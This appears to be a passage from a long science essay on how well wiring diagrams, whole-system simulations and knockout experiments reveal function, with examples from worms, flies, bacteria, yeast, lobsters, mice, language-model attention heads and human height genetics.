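Wiring might be a poor guide to how the brain is organised, as well as to individual signals. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) divided the head's 188 neurons into modules, groups with similar patterns of connections, once using the wiring and once using the measured signals. The wiring had 20 modules and the signals had six. The two divisions had little in common, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. Forcing both networks to have the same number of modules did not improve the match.

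The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a module in both networks. These neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Dvali and colleagues also listed the best-connected neurons in each network, and the two lists shared only AVEL and AVER, a pair that helps the worm crawl backwards.

At almost the same time, the group reported a result that seems to contradict this. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, by Matthew Creamer, Leifer and others, describes a model fitted to the recordings from the stimulation experiments. In the model, each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, plus noise, and weights can be nonzero only where the worm has a synapse. In worms not used for fitting, the model's match to the measured responses was 92% as good as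 the match between repeated measurements. Models with the same number of connections in scrambled positions did far worse. Adding connections that the worm doesn't have did not improve the model.

The two results are compatible because a direct connection and a response are different things. Let A be the table of connection strengths, u the stimulation and x the resulting activity. If the stimulation stays on and the activity settles down, a linear model without noise gives

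$$x = (I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots)\,u$$

In this sum, the I term represents the original stimulation, the A term its effect after one synapse, the A² term its effect after two, and so on. Dvali and colleagues compared the modules of A with those of something like the whole sum, and the two sets can be quite different.

Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength 0.8, and neuron 2 excites neurons 3 and 4 with the same strength. Neuron 1 also inhibits neuron 3 directly, with strength 0.64. Stimulating neuron 1 then leaves neuron 3 unchanged, because the direct effect of −0.64 cancels the indirect effect of 0.8 × 0.8. Neuron 4 responds with 0.64, although it has no synapse from neuron 1. A directly connected pair therefore shows no response and a pair with no direct connection shows a strong one, even though every signal travelled along the wiring. If the wiring were scrambled so that no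 path led from neuron 1 to neuron 4, no choice of connection strengths could reproduce these results. The pharynx remains a separate module because few paths lead out of it.

It is less clear why Randi and colleagues had such poor results after fitting the strengths to the same kind of data. The simplifying assumptions in their fit may have contributed more to this than the wiring did. The role of neuropeptides is also unsettled. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may be very important for particular connections even if it accounts for little overall, and that variation between worms could hide some of it.

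A model restricted to synapses might also attribute the effect of a peptide drifting between two cells to a chain of neurons that happens to link them. The scrambled control shows that synapse positions contain a lot of information, but not that the model has found the right path for each signal. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, made a similar point to The Transmitter and suggested testing the model on a part of the worm whose pathways biologists already understand fairly well.

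### Two models of the fruit fly

In 2012, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon publicly debated whether connectomes, complete maps of a brain's wiring, would be worth having. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts that Seung expected them to reveal the brain's computations, while Movshon argued that knowing every connection would not explain how signals become thought and behaviour. The connectome of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, was completed long after the debate. Two models published in 2024 are probably the best evidence so far for Seung's side.

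Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave identically, that the wiring repeats across the visual field, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. These assumptions left 734 unknown parameters, compared with more than a million without the wiring map.

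The group trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. A small additional network turned the neurons' activity into the estimate, but it received the activity from only one moment at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing moments, so the modelled neurons had to make that comparison.

The group trained 50 versions of the model, took the ten that did best at the task, and compared them with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 types of neuron respond more to brightening or to darkening. The typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's two well-known types of motion detector, detect motion, and that the neurons that feed into them have no preferred direction of motion.

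Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. With the true wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still predicted the responses to brightening and darkening, but did badly on the direction of motion. Models trained with only a list of which cell types connect to which predicted neural activity poorly. Training also gave the 50 versions different values for the unknown numbers, so the predictions most versions share are more trustworthy than the details of any one version.

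Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made a much cruder model of far more of the brain. Its roughly 127,400 neurons all follow the same rule. Each input raises or lowers a neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses in that connection, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. The group used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to set whether each connection raises or lowers voltage. They took the other constants from earlier work, except for the effect of a single synapse, which they chose themselves.

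A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, and in every run the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. After they shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached that neuron in one of 100 runs.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to see which would make the proboscis extend. Of the 11 types that had activated the motor neuron in the model, 10 extended the proboscis in real flies, as did four of the other 95. The model was right for 95% of the types, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 87%. Getting 10 of the 11 positive predictions right is more impressive, because only about one type in eight extends the proboscis.

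Some of the model's errors were informative. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it did not do so in the model. Phantom probably inhibits a neuron that inhibits the pathway to the motor neuron, so activating Phantom lifts that inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to lift. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The group suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides. When they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

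Both models did best on simple functions that biologists already knew a lot about. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier recorded from many types of neuron in the fly's visual system and found that types with partly similar connections did not necessarily respond similarly. Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations based on the connectome may give a sketch of what an area does but are not useful at a finer resolution. The fly connectomes also leave out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons, and Eve Marder expects adding them to change a lot.

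### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Realistic behaviour is much weaker evidence for a model than correct predictions about individual neurons. Brunton, Abe and colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting the worm's connectome to a simulated fly.

The fly's body had 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The group fed the sensors' signals at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally senses. The signals passed through the worm's network, whose connections stayed fixed. A separate artificial network, the decoder, then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 joints in the fly's six legs. The group trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many small changes and keeps those that improve the score. The score measured how closely the legs' movements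 matched recordings of real flies.

The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though its wiring came from a worm. Worms have no legs and move by wriggling, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Realistic walking therefore can't be evidence that the wiring behind it is a fly's. A real fly connectome with the same kind of decoder would have produced walking that looked just as convincing and was no better as evidence.

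Brunton and colleagues believe that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning happened in the decoder. One reviewer complained that they hadn't tested this. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. Running the model with random wiring would help settle this. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of control and had no trained decoder, and Lappalainen and colleagues made sure that their decoder could not do the task alone. That is why we can learn something about the fly from both studies.

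In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. By these definitions, the digital sphinx is a simulation of a walking fly but clearly not an emulation. They also consider working out function from structure alone an unsolved problem.

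### A whole cell in a computer

A cell's genome lists most of its parts. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of the entire life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The simulation included the role of every gene whose function biologists knew.

No single type of equation suits everything a cell does, so the group divided the work among 28 smaller models, for processes such as metabolism, copying DNA and making proteins. Each one calculates what its process does in one second, given the current number of every kind of molecule. The program then updates those numbers and repeats until the cell divides. The model has more than 1,900 parameters, which they collected from over 900 publications. Many of the measurements came from other species. A run took about ten hours, roughly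 as long as the real bacterium takes to divide.

The group switched off each gene in the model to see whether the cell could still grow and divide, and the results agreed with laboratory experiments 79% of the time. Someone who called every gene essential would have been right about as often, because John Glass and colleagues had found in 2006 that 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes were essential. The model did distinguish essential genes from others better than chance, but the 79% figure doesn't show how much better.

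The whole-cell model's mistakes were more useful. The simulated cell died without the gene *lpdA*, but real bacteria lacking it survived and grew more slowly. Karr and colleagues searched the genome and found a similar gene, *nox*, whose product may do part of the same job. A year later, *Accelerated Discovery via a Whole-Cell Model* compared simulated and measured growth for other bacteria with a missing gene. Where the two disagreed, the group worked out which enzyme would have to work at a different speed to explain the gap, then confirmed predictions of this kind in the laboratory. Modeling the whole cell helps here because it leaves out fewer processes that could account for a disagreement.

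### The minimal cell

Another way to test a parts list is to build something from it. In *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) tried to make a bacterium with as few genes as possible, starting from a relative of *M. genitalium*. They based their first design on what biologists knew about each gene and on limited data from experiments that disrupt genes at random, but it did not produce a living cell. They succeeded after they used better experiments to identify the genes a cell needs to grow at a reasonable rate, including many it can barely survive without.

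The result, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, fewer than any organism known to grow independently in nature. Nobody knew the function of 149 of them, almost a third. The group had removed nearly every gene they could, so most of these 149 must do something important. Because the group could build a working cell from its complete genome sequence without knowing what many of the genes did, building a system from a complete parts list is a weaker test of understanding than building it from an account of how it works.

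The cells also grew into irregular shapes. A later version with 19 of the removed genes restored, JCVI-syn3A, divides normally. Pelletier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic Requirements for Cell Division in a Genomically Minimal Cell*, traced the difference to seven of these genes. Two were already known to take part in cell division. Four make proteins of unknown function in or near the cell's membrane, and one makes an enzyme that acts on an unknown substance.

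Simulations of this cell have become very detailed. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Behaviors Emerge from Simulations of a Living Minimal Cell*, modelled the cell's metabolism and how it copies and reads its genes. In *Bringing the Genetically Minimal Cell to Life on a Computer in 4D*, the same group tracked molecules in three dimensions through a complete cell cycle of about 100 minutes. The simulated cells took about as long to divide as real ones, and the simulations also reproduced other measurements, such as how long the cell's messenger RNA lasts.

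The group used microscope images to constrain how the simulated cell grows and changes shape. This is a sensible way to deal with missing knowledge, but it means a successful simulated division doesn't explain what the seven genes do. The images play a similar role to Brunton's decoder, although they fill a much smaller gap, and most of the rest of the model is based on measured chemistry.

### From a running model to a usable account

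Researchers can use these models to run experiments that would be hard to do on an animal or a cell, such as silencing each of 200 neurons in turn. But a run gives a result without the reason for it, as with climate simulations and the simulation built from the 6502's complete wiring list. To find the reason, researchers have to study the model much as they would study the original system.

The best explanation to come out of the *M. genitalium* model is short. Simulated cells varied a lot in how long they waited before starting to copy their DNA and in how long the copying took, but the total time varied much less. Karr and colleagues traced this to the supply of DNA building blocks, which a cell accumulates while it waits. A cell that starts late has a large stock and copies quickly, whereas one that starts early soon runs out and can copy only as fast as its metabolism makes more. This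 evens out the length of the cell cycle without any dedicated control system. A person can remember this explanation and look for the same effect in other bacteria without knowing the model's 1,900 parameters. It remains a hypothesis until someone tests it in real cells.

Shiu and colleagues used their fly model in a similar way. Strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons made 455 neurons in the model fire. They then activated and silenced the most responsive of these individually, and found 47 that could drive the motor neuron, 14 of which were also necessary for a normal response to sugar. Fourteen neurons are few enough to draw on a page and test in flies. This approach works only if a behaviour depends mainly on a small part of the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives some reason to hope that many behaviours do. In its simplified model of the whole fly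 brain, small and largely independent groups of neurons best describe the activity, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it. Nobody yet knows whether this holds in real flies.

It is also possible to start with a model small enough to understand. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, wanted to know how the worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards. They modelled only 15 neurons, and took the activity of 112 others from recordings instead of simulating it. The activity x of neuron i follows

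$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \beta\sum_j W_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\,\max(x_j, 0)$$

The first term on the right gives each neuron two stable levels of activity, one low and one high. The second, for electrical synapses, pulls connected neurons towards the same level. The third, for chemical synapses, lets active neurons raise or lower the activity of others. A reader can see from the equation alone how a group of neurons could switch together when its inputs change. The model's switching closely resembles the switching in the recordings.

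Morrison and Young achieved this clarity by leaving things out. In their model, the 15 neurons cannot influence the 112 that drive them, although they do in the worm. The model also lacks two types of neuron with a strong role in crawling, because the recordings did not include them. A larger model could include what they left out, but it would be harder to see why it switched.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung reasoned from the wiring, without a simulation, that six types of neuron in the fly's visual system respond to the orientation of what the fly sees and help it see shapes. Readers can therefore follow the argument without running a model, and experimenters can test it by showing flies lines at different angles.

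## Experiments that remove or alter one part

Biologists often find out what a part does by removing it and seeing what goes wrong. If a bird can no longer sing after losing a brain area, or a cell can no longer make an amino acid after losing a gene, they infer that the missing part normally does that job. But the experiment shows only that the behaviour depended on the part, in the animals or cells tested and under those conditions. To conclude that this is the part's function, experimenters also have to assume that no other part took over, that the rest of the system kept working normally, and that the behaviour they tested isn't one of many that need the part.

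### From a gene to a drug

These assumptions sometimes hold, and the method can then be very productive. Liver cells remove cholesterol from the blood using surface receptors, and the gene *PCSK9* encodes a protein that makes cells destroy those receptors. In 2003 a French group found mutations in this gene in families with dangerously high cholesterol. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues then looked for people in whom the gene was broken, and reported in 2006 that about 2.6% of the Black participants in a long-running American study had a mutation that disabled one copy. Carriers' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, was 28% lower on average. Their risk of coronary heart disease was 88% lower, though this estimate came from fewer than a hundred carriers.

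Drug companies developed antibodies that block the protein, and American regulators approved two of them in 2015. In a trial with 27,564 patients, one of these drugs lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% and reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by 15% over about two years. The mutation probably protects people more than the drug does because it keeps their cholesterol low all their lives.

Biologists didn't need an account of the whole body to infer that blocking the protein PCSK9 would lower cholesterol. The inference was fairly safe because making the protein more active raised cholesterol, disabling it lowered cholesterol, and biologists could trace the steps in between. At least one woman with no working copy of the PCSK9 gene was healthy, which suggested that blocking the protein would do little harm.

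### Backups

Removing a part may have no effect because another part does the same job. Suppose a cell has two enzymes, A and B, which can each produce up to 100 units of a nutrient per hour. The cell usually needs 60 units per hour to grow at full speed, but 150 under stress. If it gets less than it needs, it grows proportionally more slowly.

| Cell | Most it can make | Growth, needing 60 | Growth, needing 150 |
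|---|---|---|---|
| Both enzymes | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Without A | 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Without B | 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under normal conditions, someone who removed enzymes A and B one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the cell can't grow when both are missing. Someone who added A to a cell with neither enzyme would see growth rise from 0 to 1 and might give A all the credit. How much A contributes therefore depends on whether B is present. Under stress, removing either enzyme would reduce growth, because the other can't meet the whole demand alone.

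Geneticists have removed nearly every one of the about 6,000 genes in baker's yeast. *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* reports that 1,105 genes are essential when yeast grows in a rich medium with glucose, so yeast can survive there after losing any one of the others, or about four genes in five. However, according to *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*, Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand conditions and concluded that yeast needs 97% of its genes for optimal growth in at least one of them. A deletion without an effect may mean that the gene has a backup, or only that the cell didn't need the gene under the conditions tested.

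### Removing genes in pairs

The direct way to look for backups is to remove two genes at once. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, built more than 23 million yeast strains with two mutations each and measured how well they grew. In studies like this, geneticists usually assume that two unrelated mutations multiply. If one mutant grows at 0.9 of the normal rate and another at 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.72. The interaction between genes A and B is the difference between the actual and the expected growth:

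$$\varepsilon_{AB} = f_{AB} - f_A f_B$$

For the two enzymes under normal conditions, this is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, an extreme negative interaction. A positive interaction means that the double mutant grows better than expected. Suppose two proteins are useless without each other, and losing either one reduces growth to 0.8. Losing the second does no further harm, so the double mutant also grows at 0.8 instead of the expected 0.64, and the interaction is +0.16.

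Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions between genes. At an intermediate level of confidence, the average gene had a negative interaction with about 2% of the genes they tested and a positive one with about 1%. Most double mutants therefore behaved roughly as expected from the single mutants, which is encouraging for experiments on single genes.

A negative interaction doesn't always indicate a backup. The group couldn't delete essential genes, so they used mutants in which these genes worked poorly. Among pairs of essential genes whose proteins belong to the same molecular machine, 63% had a negative interaction, presumably because two faulty parts impair a machine more than one does.

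The full list of a gene's interactions is more informative than any one of them. Genes with very similar lists often encode parts of the same machine or pathway, while genes with somewhat similar lists tend to work in the same process or compartment of the cell. The group could therefore recover much of the cell's organisation just by measuring how fast colonies grew. They also used the lists to predict what genes of unknown function do. One essential gene had a list much like those of genes that cut messenger RNA to the right length and finish its end. When the group impaired this gene, the cells often cut their messenger RNA in the wrong place, as predicted.

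Removing genes in pairs can still miss a function that three genes share. Yeast has about 36 billion possible sets of three genes. Two studies by Kuzmin and colleagues, reanalysed in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, measured about 450,000 of them.

Doctors use negative interactions to treat cancer. Some tumours have lost the gene *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, which cells need for one method of repairing broken DNA. Drugs such as olaparib block PARP, a protein involved in other kinds of DNA repair. Most healthy cells survive when PARP is blocked, but these tumour cells often die.

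### Damage that spreads

Neuroscientists can silence a brain area for a few minutes with a drug, or for a fraction of a second with light. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that this can make an area's role look larger than it is, even though brief silencing seems cleaner than destroying the area because the brain has no time to adapt.

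Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. When they injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex, the rats became much worse at the task. Yet rats that had permanently lost a larger part of their motor cortex performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat that underwent both procedures did badly on the lowest dose of the drug, but did as well as ever ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the researchers discovered this difference after an injection accidentally damaged one rat's brain.

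The group then studied zebra finches, because biologists know much more about the circuit that produces birdsong. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area thought to control the song's timing. Silencing Nif with muscimol reduced the birds' songs to something like the babbling of young birds, or of adults without a working HVC. The same dose just above Nif, and nearer to HVC, had no effect, so the change was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. But after the group destroyed Nif, birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

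Recordings from HVC explained the difference. As soon as Nif was gone, HVC's activity dropped sharply and its pattern during song became abnormal, but both recovered over the next few days. In a simulation, HVC could recover if its neurons became easier to excite, which made up for the missing input, and the real neurons may do something similar. So silencing Nif disrupted the song by disrupting HVC, even though HVC could produce the song without Nif once it had adjusted.

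Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" for a behaviour if other areas need its activity but not information from it, and "instructive" if it provides information or computation that they can't get elsewhere. They conclude that Nif and the motor cortex are permissive for these skills. It seems unlikely that the animals recovered by relearning the skills with other areas, because they had no practice after the lesion and regained their own individual movements and songs.

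Temporary failure followed by recovery can also indicate a real backup. Primates have two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. *Methods matter* reports that permanently losing one of them causes only temporary difficulties, while losing both causes lasting ones. Destroying either area alone would make it look as permissive as Nif. To tell the two cases apart, experimenters have to look for a second area whose loss does lasting harm only when the first is gone too.

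### Necessary but not specific

A computer can't add numbers without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't do the adding. In a cell, it is harder to avoid confusing a part that a function depends on with the part that performs it, because biologists may not know which parts only keep the others running.

*The Antifungal Eugenol Perturbs Dual Aromatic and Branched-Chain Amino Acid Permeases* investigates how eugenol, the main ingredient of clove oil, harms fungi. The researchers grew about 4,700 yeast deletion strains with a low dose of eugenol and listed those whose colonies shrank by 70% or more in at least two of three repeats. They sensibly excluded strains that lacked genes for resistance to many drugs. Yeast needs those genes to cope with many poisons, including eugenol, so they reveal little about what eugenol in particular does. The study concluded that eugenol disrupts proteins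 that carry certain amino acids into the cell.

This precaution works only if someone has already tested the same deletions against other drugs. Costanzo and colleagues used their much larger set of results to score how varied each gene's negative interactions were. The genes for Hsp90 scored among the highest. Hsp90 is a protein that helps many other proteins keep their proper shape and affects many signalling pathways. So if a cell with faulty Hsp90 can't do something, that is weak evidence that Hsp90 has a special role in that task. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their "Donkey Kong transistors", and testing more programs would have helped.

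### The same rhythm from different settings

Experimenters usually remove a part from several animals and average the results, which makes sense if the animals are built alike. But neural circuits can show degeneracy, meaning that different parts or settings produce the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, examined the extent of degeneracy in a small circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. The circuit's neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

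They simplified the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have five or six strengths, from zero to a level that dominates the receiving neuron. There were also five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

Of the roughly 20 million model circuits, about 4 million, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. The group then compared their rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature was within the normal range for lobsters. These circuits included every combination of the model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength the group had tried, including zero. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even among circuits whose rhythms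 differed from a chosen rhythm by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the whole range.

Averages can be misleading when different combinations of values produce the same behavior. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two synapses multiply to about 9. One animal has strengths of 1 and 9 and another has 9 and 1, so both circuits work. The average strengths are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a circuit with those strengths wouldn't work.

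Degeneracy also makes it risky to generalise from one ablation. Some of the successful model circuits lacked a connection that was strong in others. Cutting that connection may stop the rhythm in the circuits that have it, but changes nothing in those that don't. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes this as an opportunity, because disturbing circuits that behave identically can reveal how they differ.

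It is less clear how much real lobsters vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is a good way to find out how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues had cited measurements showing that the same current can differ severalfold between animals, but the strengths in their simulations differed by up to a hundredfold. They also acknowledged that a real circuit has to keep working when various chemicals alter its neurons and synapses, which might rule out many of their solutions. Their simulations still show that a normal rhythm is weak evidence about the settings that produce it, much as a good fit is weak evidence about the parameters of a sloppy model.

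Some settings may matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of 100 model circuits with different settings but similar rhythms, found that changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the neurons themselves.

### Silencing one side, then both

With better-designed experiments, researchers can learn from a system's backups instead of being hindered by them. Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) describes how Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues did this in mice. The mice had to remember which way to move until they were allowed to move, and neurons near the front of the brain stayed active while they waited. When the group used a laser to briefly silence these neurons on one side of the brain, the activity soon returned, and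 the mice usually still moved in the correct direction.

The way activity recovered ruled out the existing models, in which it resumed from where it had stopped and so stayed behind schedule. In the mice, activity caught up to the level it would have reached without the interruption. This suggested that the silenced neurons were receiving the missing information from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate was the matching area on the other side of the brain.

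When the group silenced both sides, the activity recovered poorly and the mice often moved the wrong way, which suggests that no third area was supplying the information. The group then disconnected the two sides and silenced only one. Activity on that side failed to recover, even though the other side was still working. So each side could hold the plan by itself and restore the other through the connection. If the group had only silenced one side with the connection intact, that side would have seemed hardly to matter.

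Mice differ in how much each side of the frontal cortex depends on the other. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both sides at once while mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right. In many mice, each side kept its information while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side also wiped out the information on the right, and neither side recovered well. Silencing the right side in those mice had little effect on the left.

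In some mice, the right side's copy of the information depended on the left's. Researchers who only recorded from the two sides might have assumed that each backed up the other, because both contained the same information before the laser came on. The dependence seems to come partly from training. These mice had used their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side of the brain. When the group trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right side tended to drive the left instead.

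### Self-repair in language models

Language models also compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers, which move information between words, one at a time from a model that was recalling facts. A later attention layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so would naturally encourage a network to develop backups.

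Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A model gives every possible next word a score, and each head adds something to that score directly. A head can also affect the score indirectly, through later components that use its output. The amount of self-repair is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

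Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the correct word's score. If researchers remove that contribution and nothing else changes, the score should fall by 2. If it falls by only 0.5, self-repair is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Rushing and Nanda tested every attention head in Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed each head's contribution by resampling and focused on the 2% of tokens where that head normally had the largest direct effect. For many of the heads in the later layers, the components that came after them compensated only partly, so removing a head still made a small difference.

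A model can show self-repair after a part is removed even if no other part takes over its work. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 Small completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Three heads copy that name to the output, while two later "negative" heads reduce the score of words that the model is already about to repeat. Suppose the copying heads add 3 and the negative heads take away 1, for a total of 2. Without the copying heads, the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so the total falls by 2, to 0, instead of by 3. The difference of 1 counts as self-repair, although no component has taken over the copying. In the real network, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The fly neuron called Phantom also works by lifting inhibition, so this is not limited to artificial networks.

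Damage can spread in a language model as it does in the finches, a parallel that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also draw in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. One example is the context distortion that Geng and colleagues found, in which a working component fails because its input has changed. A finch's HVC can adjust to its new input over a few days, but a trained model's weights are fixed, so researchers can't wait for it to recover. They can, however, choose a less disruptive replacement than zeros. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes heads attend equally to every word so far, so they are no longer selective but still pass on a signal. It does this to four, six or all eight heads in a layer at once.

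Researchers could copy the yeast experiments by removing attention heads from GPT-2 Small two at a time. Its 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, and testing them on a computer would be far easier than growing 23 million yeast strains. Heads with similar lists of interactions might work together, as many yeast genes do, but testing pairs could still miss backups made of three or more heads.

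## How many causes matter in genetics and economics

Geneticists can delete yeast genes one at a time to see what each one affects. They can't do this to people, so they look at the millions of places where people's DNA differs and check which differences correlate with height. Economists do something similar when they search hundreds of statistics for the ones that predict growth or crime. If a handful of causes accounted for most of the variation, a list of them would be a good start on a short mechanistic description.

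### Twelve thousand variants for height

Most DNA differences between people involve a single letter of the genetic code. Geneticists call a place where people differ in this way a SNP. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so at most SNPs a person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter. In a genome-wide association study, researchers record about a million SNPs in each of many people. For each SNP, they estimate how much a trait changes, on average, with each extra copy of the letter. With this many tests, the usual one-in-twenty standard would produce thousands of chance findings, so researchers accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests.

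They can then add up the results for each person in a polygenic score:

$$S = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Here x is the number of copies a person has at SNP i, and β is the estimated effect of each copy. A fair test is out-of-sample prediction, in which researchers calculate scores for people outside the study and compare them with those people's actual heights.

Geneticists once expected a few genes to account for most traits. A 1999 study suggested that perhaps more than 15 places in the genome affect the risk of autism. The geneticist Jonathan Pritchard remembers thinking that this was a lot, according to Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*.

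Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data on 5.4 million people from 281 studies. They found 12,111 SNPs that were independently associated with height. A score based on these explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and a score based on about 1.1 million SNPs explained 45%. The average height of a person's parents predicted height roughly as well as either score, explaining about 44% of the variation. Combining the two raised the figure to about 55%, because a score can distinguish between siblings, who have the same parental average.

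Nobody can reason with the 12,111 terms in the smaller score, though a statistician could call it a sparse model because it uses less than 1% of the nearly 1.4 million SNPs tested. To see why a shorter list would do badly, suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects and people inherit them independently. The variances of independent contributions add up, so each variant explains 0.01% of the genetic variance. Ten variants explain 0.1%, and a thousand explain 10%. A score based on ten variants would have a correlation of only about 0.03 with a score based on all 10,000.

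Real effects are less equal than this. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) cites an earlier study in which the 697 strongest signals explained 16% of the variation in height. Those signals are about 6% as numerous as the variants Yengo and colleagues found, but they explain 40% as much of the variation. The strongest few hundred variants therefore each explain more on average than the rest, but no short list explains most of the variation.

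About three quarters of the participants were of mainly European ancestry, and the 12,111 SNPs predicted height much less well in people of other ancestries, explaining only 10–20% of the variation. The estimated effects were similar across groups, so different genes are probably not the main reason for the drop. Most of these SNPs probably predict height only because they lie near a variant that affects it, and people usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. A SNP that has a correlation of 0.9 with the variant captures 81% of that variant's contribution, but only 25% in a population where the correlation is 0.5. Yengo and colleagues estimate that differences in these correlations, and in how common the variants are, account for up to 84% of the loss of accuracy between people of European and African ancestry.

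### Core and peripheral genes

The number of variants that affect one trait is surprising because biologists usually explain a trait by a few pathways. Boyle and colleagues found that in three diseases, including schizophrenia, the relevant genes stood out only weakly. Each functional category of genes contributed to the heritability (the share of variation due to genetic differences) roughly in proportion to its size. Protein binding contributed the most for all three diseases because it was the largest category. Genes active mainly in the brain contributed more per variant to schizophrenia, but genes active in most tissues contributed more in total because there are more of them. DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing.

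Boyle and colleagues proposed the "omnigenic" model to explain this pattern. In the model, a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. The other genes active in the same tissue, called peripheral genes, affect the trait by changing how core genes work. Genes regulate one another in dense networks, so almost any active gene is only a few steps from a core gene.

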